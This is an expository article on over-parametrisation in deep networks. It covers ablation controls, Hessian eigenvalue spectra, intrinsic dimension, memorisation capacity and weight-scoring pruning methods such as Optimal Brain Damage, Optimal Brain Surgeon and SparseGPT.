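# Over-parametrisation and the search for small, high-impact parameter subsets in deep networks

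## Parameters, ablation and what it means for a subset to matter

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Most parameters are weights, the entries of weight matrices. A weight matrix *W* turns a list of input numbers *x* into a list of output numbers *xW*, and the weight in row *i* and column *j* determines how much input *i* contributes to output *j*. Some networks also have biases, which are constants added to outputs regardless of the input. Large language models have billions of parameters, and researchers have repeatedly found small subsets with disproportionately large effects. What such a finding means depends on which test the researchers ran, and the tests are easy to confuse.

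Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a score called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a text. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this step over many batches of text. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average loss is the same as if it had picked evenly among ten tokens each time.

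### The transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many blocks of the same design. Each token enters as a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel shared by all the blocks. For each token, the stream holds one vector, the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. Each block reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back.

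A block has two parts. In the attention part, several heads work side by side. A head scores the current token and the earlier ones for relevance, takes an average of their contents weighted by those scores, and writes it to the current token's stream, so that attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. In the version that Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, it has three matrices:

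*h* = Swish(*x* W_gate) ⊗ (*x* W_up), output = *h* W_down

The up-projection and the gate-projection each turn the stream's vector into a longer one. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero. ⊗ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, so the gate scales each entry. The down-projection maps the result back to the stream's width. Each entry of *h* is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation.

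*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B: 32 blocks, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons per block. Each feed-forward matrix therefore has about 58.7 million weights (4,096 × 14,336). Each block has three of these matrices, so together they hold 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters.

### More parameters than the job needs

A network is over-parametrised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data or to perform its task. According to classical statistics, such a network can fit noise in its training data and then fail on new examples. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that this holds only up to a point. As they enlarged their models, error on new examples fell, rose to a peak around the size at which the model could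 just fit every training example, and then fell again, typically below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. At the peak, the model can fit all the data only with contorted functions. Larger models can fit the data exactly in many ways, including with smoother functions, which training tends to favour.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model holds some 3.6 gigabytes, while the 15 trillion tokens used to train one recent model of that size take up about 7 terabytes. Such a model cannot fit its training data exactly, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) accordingly remarks that large language models are in many cases not over-parametrised. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena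 Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale language models. Morris and colleagues did observe it, but at the point where the data begins to exceed what the model can store, and ordinary training runs are far past that point. For a large language model, then, "over-parametrised" has to mean that it has more parameters than a particular task requires. Researchers have to test whether that is true by removing parameters or holding them fixed.

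### Taking parameters away

Pruning permanently removes weights, usually in the hope of saving memory or time without losing performance. A mask records which weights stay, with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to drop. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry leaves a subnetwork. Ablation can use the same arithmetic, but the experimenter disables part of the network to see what changes.

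How much a component appears to matter can depend heavily on how it is disabled. Suppose a weight *w* multiplies an activation *a* whose average over many inputs is *ā*. The weight's contribution is *wa* = *wā* + *w*(*a* − *ā*). Setting the weight to zero removes both terms. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, removes only the second term and keeps the constant *wā*, to which the rest of the network has adjusted. If the activation hardly varies between inputs, zeroing the weight may therefore do serious damage while mean ablation does almost none.

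Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that looked important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and the wrong answer by 27%, while setting twelve random neurons to zero had no measurable effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with their averages over other capital questions, or with their values on a single other question, also had almost no effect. Their activations typically differed by 0.12 from an average with a magnitude of about 2.5. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

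Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that an ablation can do. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them a value that suggests a different input or that they never met in training. Zero is often such a value, and resampling, which copies in the activation from a random other input, can mislead later layers too. They propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. On a task where GPT-2-small has to work out which of two people receives a gift, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much harm as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the component's apparent importance under those two methods was an effect of the replacement value.

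The choice of replacement value in an ablation does not always affect the conclusions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Still, a claim that ablating part of a network "destroys" a capability is incomplete without a description of what replaced that part.

### Four claims and their controls

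The most common claim about a subset is that it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the subset is removed. Removing any parameters does some harm, so an experimenter should at least compare the result with that of removing a random subset of equal size. Li and Subramani also give the random subset the same number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the targeted one. They subtract the accuracy left after the targeted removal from the accuracy left after the random removal, and define necessity as this difference divided by the intact model's accuracy. If an edit shifts weights instead of zeroing them, the random edit needs to shift them by the same amount. *DV-Lens* (2026) paired each edit to columns of weights with one of the same magnitude in a random direction. The targeted edits succeeded 30.8% of the time, and the random edits 3.1%.

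However, random subsets are a weak control because most parts of a network have little effect. Yavuz's twelve neurons had a much larger effect than random subsets did. A stricter control compares the chosen set with others that resemble it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared a group of attention heads with 200 groups of the same size, drawn from the same layers and similar on six measured features. In one comparison, the chosen group had an effect of 1.09, and none of the 200 exceeded 0.06.

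A subset is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when the other weights are removed or reset. The result depends heavily on how those other weights are treated. An experimenter may set them to zero or, in a model that has had further training, return them to their earlier values. Resetting them preserves much of what the model could already do. The control is again other subsets of the same size, since a large enough random subset might also be sufficient. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in each of five models, and in each found only one pair that met its standard of sufficiency.

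Such uniqueness is not typical. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar, and copied in the activations of twelve neurons from the simpler question about the film's main character. In 28 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar). In 17 of those cases, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons was enough to cause the switch. Such redundancy also makes tests of necessity less reliable. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that a part may affect the behaviour only once the main circuit is gone, so removing that part from the intact model would not reveal its role.

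A subset is trainable if the model can learn a task when only that subset is trained and every other parameter is frozen. Lottery tickets, sparse subnetworks that train as well as the full network, involve a related claim, but the other weights are removed instead of frozen. A fair control trains a random subset with the same number of parameters, on the same data and with its own best step size. If the random subset learns just as well, the result shows how little this network has to change to learn the task, and the choice of parameters does not explain it. The comparison should also include the model's score before training, because a capable model may need only a small change.

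Finally, a subset is specific if removing it harms one capability and leaves others nearly intact. Testing this requires measuring the other capabilities, which many studies that test for necessity don't do. Li and Subramani compare how much a task suffers when its own subset is removed with how much it suffers when the subsets found for other tasks are removed. It also helps to know how fragile each task is, because a hard task may fail first under any damage. A subset can then look specific to arithmetic only because arithmetic breaks easily.

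### A network with three parameters

An invented example shows how far apart the four claims can lie. Two sensors report 1 when a door or a window is open and 0 when it is closed. A small network should output 1 for each that is closed:

door closed = max(0, *b* + *p* × door sensor)

window closed = max(0, *b* + *q* × window sensor)

Training has set *p* and *q* to −1 and the shared bias *b* to 1, so both answers are always right. Suppose each sensor reads 0 half the time, so a constant answer scores 50%. For the trainable test, suppose the network has learned only about the window, so *b* is 1, *q* is −1 and *p* is still 0.

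| Subset | Door accuracy, subset removed | Window accuracy, subset removed | Door accuracy, all else removed | Door accuracy, only the subset trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *p* | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| *b* and *p* | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The bias is necessary for the door answer but passes none of the other tests. On its own it outputs a constant, and removing it ruins the window answer just as much. The weight *p* is necessary, specific and trainable, but useless without the bias. Together the two are sufficient but no longer specific. A researcher could honestly describe the parameters in any of these rows as "the parameters that detect a closed door". If the bias came from a neuron whose activation is 1 on every input, mean ablation of that neuron would change nothing, while zero ablation would ruin both answers.

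### What counts as one

Researchers also measure subsets in different units. The smallest is the single weight, and in some language models removing just one can ruin the output. A feed-forward neuron in Llama 3 8B has 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of three matrices. So "0.01% of the model" could mean about 800,000 weights scattered anywhere, the same number concentrated in 65 neurons, or 0.01% of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, which is 46.

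A direction in a matrix is harder to count because it is the product of two lists of numbers, one for the input side and one for the output side, and that product spreads over the whole matrix. For one of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward matrices, 18,432 numbers describe a direction, about 0.0002% of the model. Removing that direction can alter all 58.7 million entries in the matrix, or 0.7% of the model. Both counts are correct, though they differ by a factor of about 3,000. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the individual weights, which is a good reason to work with directions even though they are harder to count.

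The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are among the larger subsets. Such a model replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *LIMINAL* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3's dimensions as a stream of 7,168 numbers and experts 2,048 neurons wide, which gives about 44 million weights per expert. That is 55 times the 800,000 weights that make up 0.01% of Llama 3 8B.

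The choice of unit can change the conclusion about whether a subset matters, as well as the percentage reported. Li and Subramani searched five models for the parts behind six tasks, first among whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and then among single neurons. With whole parts, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' sets, or 5.4 points more under a different method of ranking the parts. With neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points respectively. However, the neuron sets overlapped little between examples of the same task. Even single neurons may be too coarse a unit, since one neuron may serve several unrelated features, a condition known as superposition.

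## Why large networks have more parameters than directions that matter

A network with a billion parameters is a point in a space with a billion axes, and any change to its weights is a step in some direction from that point. Setting one weight to zero is a step along one axis, but most changes move many weights at once. Some steps ruin the network and others barely affect it. The directions that matter can be far fewer than the weights, which is one precise sense in which a large network has more parameters than it needs.

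### The cost of a step

Suppose training has arrived at parameters θ*, and δ is a small step away from them. To second order, the loss after the step is

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope along parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* moves. Near the end of training the gradient ∇L is close to zero, so the last term accounts for most of the change in the loss.

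Because the Hessian is symmetric, its eigenvectors form a complete set of perpendicular directions, and the changes in loss from steps along each of them add up. A step of length *t* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λ*t*². The loss rises steeply where the eigenvalue is large and, for small steps, stays flat where it is zero. If an eigenvalue is negative, a step in that direction would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

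A model with two weights and output (w₁ + w₂)x has a flat direction, along which the loss does not change. If the correct output is x, the loss at x = 1 is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². All four entries of its Hessian are 1, so the eigenvalues are 2, for raising both weights equally, and 0, for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. All points on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 are solutions and compute the same function.

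Ablation affects the two points very differently, however. At (0.5, 0.5), zeroing either weight halves the output and raises the loss from 0 to 0.125. At (1, 0), zeroing the first weight raises the loss to 0.5, while zeroing the second changes nothing. The Hessian is nevertheless the same at both points. Over-parametrisation in this model allows one weight to produce the whole output but does not require it.

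When the loss depends only on the sum of two weights and is lowest when that sum is 1, both weights always receive the same gradient. Gradient descent therefore never changes the difference between them, so the solution it reaches depends on where it starts. From (0, 0) it reaches (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.5, −0.5) it reaches (1, 0). Another solution is (1000, −999), but removing either weight from it would make the error very large.

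With 1,000 weights in place of two, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of zero. If training starts with all the weights at zero, each ends up at 0.001, and removing any one of them raises the loss by only 0.0000005. A model can therefore have just one direction that matters without having any single weight that matters.

In real networks the flat sets are usually curved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes them through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which a whole curve or surface of parameters computes the same function. The theory assigns each solution a learning coefficient, which reflects how much of the nearby parameter space is nearly optimal. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats twice this coefficient as the effective number of parameters. This number is 1 for the two-weight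 model and ½ for a single parameter with loss w⁴. The second value is above zero, even though the Hessian at the minimum is zero, because the loss still rises as w moves away from the minimum. A zero eigenvalue therefore does not guarantee that a parameter is free to take any value.

### Measured spectra

The Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model would have 64 billion billion entries, so nobody writes it down. Researchers instead multiply it by chosen vectors, which requires only gradients at two nearby points:

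Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector and repeats such multiplications to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) of the original matrix.

Early studies used networks small enough for the Hessian's eigenvalues to be calculated exactly. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) studied networks with about 5,000 parameters and found that most eigenvalues were near zero, with a few large outliers. When they trained networks to classify artificial data with 2 to 50 clusters, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters, although the count depended on the rule used. In one run with 20 clusters, one rule gave 4 outliers and another gave 21. When they trained networks of four widths on the same 1,000 images of handwritten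 digits, the large eigenvalues hardly changed, and the additional parameters only added eigenvalues near zero.

Their explanation splits the Hessian into two sums over the training examples. For a network with one output *f* and a loss ℓ on each example,

H = (1/N) Σ ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + (1/N) Σ ℓ′ ∇²f

Each example contributes one direction to the first sum, the gradient of its output. With M parameters and N examples, at least M − N eigenvalues of that sum must be zero. Similar examples contribute similar directions, so data with a few distinct classes should produce a few large eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues argued that the second sum becomes negligible as training progresses.

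*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) confirmed the bulk and the outliers in an image classifier with 28 million parameters, again with about as many outliers as classes. But most of the bulk came from the second sum, which was never negligible. The outliers came from the first sum, and *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers* (Papyan, 2019) connects them to how the gradients cluster by class. Counting examples thus explains the few steep directions better than the many flat ones. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) attributes both to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration where many eigenvalues are exactly zero or equal. In this account, departing from that symmetry spreads the eigenvalues into the observed clusters and outliers.

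In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that more than 99.99% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero in image networks with up to tens of millions of parameters. The outliers grew much larger without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch.

Many small eigenvalues can together have a large effect. In one network without batch normalisation, eigenvalues near zero accounted for almost half the total size of all the eigenvalues. Roughly half the increase in loss from a small step in a random direction would therefore come from directions that look flat individually. There also isn't always a clear boundary between the directions that matter and the rest. According to *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), the eigenvalues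 of trained networks approximately follow a power law, so the number of directions that count as important depends on the chosen cutoff.

### Curvature in language models

Recent measurements on language models show a similar pattern, though the results are less certain for larger models. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) analyses the full Hessian of a small GPT trained on a simplified task of predicting characters in Shakespeare's text. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero, and the largest is about 217.

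*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) estimated the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model. Almost all directions fell into a single peak near zero. Granziol estimated that about one in ten billion directions, or seven of the 70 billion, most strongly determine the loss.

That number is not a reliable count. Granziol used at most ten Lanczos steps, which can separate at most ten eigenvalues, so hundreds of important directions would not have shown up individually. The method also cannot distinguish flat directions from nearly flat ones. The peak lay at 0.0145 on one text and at about 0.000001 on another. If 70 billion directions each had an eigenvalue of 0.0145, those eigenvalues would add up to about a billion, far more than the total for all the outliers.

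The most extreme eigenvalues were negative, around −82,000 on one text, where the largest positive one was about 21,000. The model was therefore not at a minimum of the loss on that text, and its eigenvalues don't simply show how much the loss rises when the parameters move in each direction. For Pythia 12B, a model with public training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of that data, but they persisted on a different dataset.

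Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended the method to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, though they call the resulting plot "only indicative". Their results are firmer for Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, whose spectra had clear outliers when the step ε between the two gradients was neither too small nor too large. With a poorly chosen ε, the smaller Pythia model's spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

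A common shortcut is to treat each layer's curvature separately, ignoring interactions between layers. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, this produced an error 94% as large as the quantity being calculated. The effect of changing one layer depends strongly on changes to the others. This is a problem for pruning methods that use curvature to score weights, because the effects of removing weights individually may not add up to the effect of removing them together.

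Flat directions also matter during training. Summarising earlier work, *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) says that parameters oscillate along the steep directions while moving slowly and steadily along the flat ones. Most of the reduction in loss comes from the slow movement. This is partly because the change in loss is half the eigenvalue times the square of the distance. A displacement of 100 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 changes the loss by 50, whereas a displacement of 0.1 along one with eigenvalue 100 changes it by 0.5. The Hessian describes small steps around the final solution, but the parameters may have moved a long way during training to reach it.

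### Training in a random subspace

A more direct way to find out how many directions a task needs is to train in only a few of them. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote the network's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pd

Here θ₀ holds the starting values of all D parameters, and P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only *d*, a short list of *k* numbers. Each number moves all the weights together, in fixed random proportions. The experimenters repeated the training with increasing *k* until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one. They called the smallest such *k* the intrinsic dimension.

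Training in random directions can work because the solutions themselves span many dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly miss another given line but hit a given plane, if both extend forever. In general, a random flat subspace of dimension *k* almost certainly meets a flat set of solutions of dimension *s* once *k* + *s* is at least D, the number of parameters. Li and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2 and so on. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, and training in random subspaces first succeeded at *k* = 10. In the two-weight model above, one random direction would be enough.

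For real networks the solution set is not flat, and success is not guaranteed. The measured numbers were still often small:

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
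| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| Large photograph collection (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |
| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |

On MNIST, Li and colleagues varied the depth and width of the fully connected network, which changed its size by a factor of 24 but its intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Some of that smaller change may have been noise. Nearly every parameter they added therefore increased the dimension of the set of solutions, not the number of dimensions needed to find one.

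Intrinsic dimension also depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks detect local patterns, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way raised the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension from 290 to 1,400. The intrinsic dimension of the fully connected network stayed at 750 because that network treats all pixel positions alike.

These numbers depend on the target performance. The 90% threshold is easy to reach on MNIST, and Li and colleagues found that matching the full performance could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) also notes that the measured value depends on the tolerance and the training algorithm. In the same paper, networks that were pruned and then trained further often achieved a low loss with fewer effective parameters than networks trained in random subspaces.

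Pruning is a special case of restricting a network to a subspace, as Li and colleagues point out. It fixes some weights at zero and leaves the others free, so its subspace is aligned with the coordinate axes. Because moving within a random subspace generally changes every weight, finding that 750 numbers suffice for MNIST does not identify 750 weights that matter.

### Two hundred numbers for a language task

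Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). Here θ₀ holds the pretrained weights instead of random ones. One task, MRPC, was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score with 207 trained numbers when each layer had a trainable scale, and with 322 when it did not. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it needed 774 with or without the scales.

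A target of "90% of full performance" is less demanding than it can sound. If normal fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, and random guessing between the task's two answers already gets about half right. The 207 numbers also depend on what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. They take up less than a kilobyte, but they can't be used without the original model and the random projection.

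Aghajanyan and colleagues then retrained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Base, from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining did not include those tasks. Easier tasks needed fewer dimensions than harder ones at every stage. Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer dimensions than smaller ones, but this comparison used existing models that also differed in training method.

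Different starting points may explain why size matters here when it hardly affected intrinsic dimension on MNIST. A randomly initialised network has to learn the whole task through the few numbers in *d*, whereas a pretrained model may already have most of the required features and need only a small adjustment to use them. A larger or better-trained model plausibly has more of these features. This also makes it less surprising that later researchers could improve a model's mathematical ability by training just thirteen numbers.

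*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a related finding by Liang and colleagues that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in reward when people fine-tune language models. Many different random subspaces can overlap with those directions, which would explain why the choice of subspace matters so little. If so, improving a skill by training a particular small set of parameters is weak evidence that the model stores the skill there.

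### Wider networks use more weights

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested whether most weights in a large network do nothing, as intrinsic dimension might suggest. They trained image classifiers of different widths, then removed the smallest weights from each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They then counted the remaining weights. If a task needed a fixed number of weights, the count would stay the same as the network grew.

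The core grew almost as fast as the network. In the fully connected networks trained on MNIST, it grew from about 115,000 weights at the standard width to about 620,000 at five times that width, while the network became roughly seven times as large. The core's share of the weights fell from 43.3% to 32.2%, but it would have fallen to 6% if the core had stayed the same size. In the residual networks, the core made up about 54% of the weights at both the standard and the double width.

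This experiment and Li and colleagues' both included fully connected networks on MNIST. As the networks grew, the number of random directions sufficient for training hardly changed, but the number of weights that survived pruning increased several-fold. The two tests measure different things, because only the first allows training. Still, we would expect this result if training spreads a similar amount of work across more weights, as it does in the 1,000-weight model that starts from zero.

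Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations: the initial weights fix the share in advance, wider networks learn different functions, or wider networks devote separate units to separate features. None accounted for all the results. The study covers only small image models, and removing the smallest weights is a crude way to find a core, because a small weight can matter more than a large one. A better search might find much smaller cores in the wide networks. Still, ordinary training clearly did not concentrate the computation in a fixed number of large weights, although this was possible.

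### When the slack runs out

In the random-label experiment, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 50,000 digit images so that the network could succeed only by memorising them. The intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 trained numbers per label. No rule could cover many images at once, so nearly every label was a separate constraint that used up some of the network's slack.

Facts about the world are often similarly arbitrary. Knowing one person's birthday does not help a model work out another's. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and estimated that they can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each weight is compressed to 8 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses synthetic biographies that give each invented person randomly chosen attributes, which amount to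 about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 24 parameters per person, or 24 million for a million people.

Morris and colleagues used a different test to reach their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn, and increased the amount until memorisation levelled off. The total memorised was roughly proportional to the model's parameter count. With ordinary text, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less of each example and began to generalise.

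*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. How much a model can store in practice depends on the facts and on how often they appear in training. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Lu and colleagues, cited in the same 2026 paper, estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

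Recognising paraphrases may therefore require only a few hundred directions in a language model, while the same weights must also store millions of unrelated facts. The counting argument of Sagun and colleagues does not guarantee any flat directions here, because the training tokens far outnumber the parameters.

Researchers measure the curvature spectra of large models on a sample of text, so a direction that matters only for an obscure fact can look flat if nothing in the sample depends on that fact. Similarly, pruning might leave the perplexity on a few encyclopaedia articles almost unchanged and still erase facts that don't appear in those articles.

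## Scoring weights one at a time

Zeroing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model one at a time to measure what each contributes would take 8 billion evaluations. Pruning methods instead use a formula to score each weight by the estimated damage from removing it, then remove the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, |w|. It needs no data, but it relies on the assumption that zeroing a small weight changes little. The effect also depends on the input the weight multiplies and on how strongly the loss responds to the result, so other scores also use activations or gradients, measured on a small sample of calibration text.

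### From the loss to a score

Zeroing weight *i* is a step of −wᵢ along one axis. For such a step, the second-order expansion of the loss becomes

ΔL ≈ −gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

where gᵢ is the gradient for that weight and Hᵢᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the Hessian.

First-order scores use |gᵢwᵢ|, which requires only gradients. In a trained model, the average gradient is close to zero because different texts pull the weight in opposite directions. If the gradient is +3 on one batch and −3 on the next, the average is 0, even though the weight matters to both batches. Averaging the absolute values gives 3 instead. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, compared the two versions by removing 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights in stages, with some training in between. Averaging absolute gradients gave a perplexity of 20.98, while averaging signed gradients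 gave 33.22, slightly worse than magnitude alone (32.64).

Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989, treats the gradient as zero and scores each weight by ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². For a quadratic loss at its minimum, removing that weight and leaving the others unchanged would raise the loss by exactly this amount. Even the Hessian's diagonal entries, Hᵢᵢ, take a lot of computation for a language model, so researchers usually replace them with the average squared gradient, E[gᵢ²], which is called the Fisher approximation. The two quantities would be equal if the model's probabilities matched the data exactly. Squaring prevents gradients of opposite sign from cancelling.

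Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, get this score with almost no extra computation. They reuse the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, already keeps. On OPT-125M, a small language model, recomputing the average from up to 2,048 text samples brought no consistent improvement. They also compared three scores by pruning this model to 90% sparsity (removing 90% of its weights), again with training along the way. The second-order score gave a perplexity of 43.84, the first-order score 54.30 and magnitude 54.79.

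Those figures come from ranking all the weights in the network together. When Jang and colleagues ranked weights only within each layer, the result for magnitude improved to 47.62, while the result for the second-order score became slightly worse. Some weight matrices have smaller entries than others, and a network-wide magnitude ranking left almost no weights in two of the matrices in each attention part. A score that estimates the change in loss has the same units everywhere, so it can be compared across matrices.

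### When the other weights can adjust

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and colleagues published in 1993, removes a weight and changes the remaining ones to compensate. It looks for the step δ that costs least among all those with δᵢ = −wᵢ. At the best step, no further change to any other weight can help, so every entry of Hδ except the *i*-th must be zero. Solving for δ gives

δ = −(wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × (column *i* of H⁻¹), with cost wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

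This requires the inverse of the whole Hessian, including the off-diagonal entries that Optimal Brain Damage ignores. A model with two weights shows how much those entries can matter. Suppose training has set both weights to 1, the loss around that point is exactly quadratic, and

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Zeroing either weight alone raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, which is its Optimal Brain Damage score. If the other weight can adjust, it rises from 1 to 1.9 and the loss increases by only 0.095, which is the Optimal Brain Surgeon score. Zeroing both weights raises the loss by ½ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9, but the two Optimal Brain Damage scores add up to 1.0 and the two Optimal Brain Surgeon scores to 0.19. The Optimal Brain Surgeon total is so far off because each score is calculated with the other weight still there to compensate. After one weight has been removed and the other has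 risen to 1.9, removing the second raises the loss by a further 1.805.

The scores can also overestimate how much removing both weights raises the loss. If the off-diagonal entries are −0.9, each weight has the same scores as before, but removing both raises the loss by only 0.1 because their effects largely cancel. No score for a single weight can distinguish these two cases. Recomputing the scores after every few removals helps, but the method still chooses greedily and may miss a pair of weights that it could have removed together with little increase in loss.

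### One layer at a time

Nobody can invert the Hessian of a large language model. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh introduced in 2023, makes the problem manageable by trying to preserve the output of each weight matrix instead of the model's loss. Let X hold the matrix's inputs on the calibration text, with one row per token and one column per input. If the weights leading to one output change by δ, the squared change in that output, summed over all tokens, is

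‖Xδ‖² = δᵀXᵀXδ

XᵀX thus takes the place of the Hessian. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs, XᵀX has about 17 million entries, and all of the matrix's outputs share it. SparseGPT scores a weight by w²/[(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable, and adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes. This is Optimal Brain Surgeon applied to a single layer, up to a constant factor.

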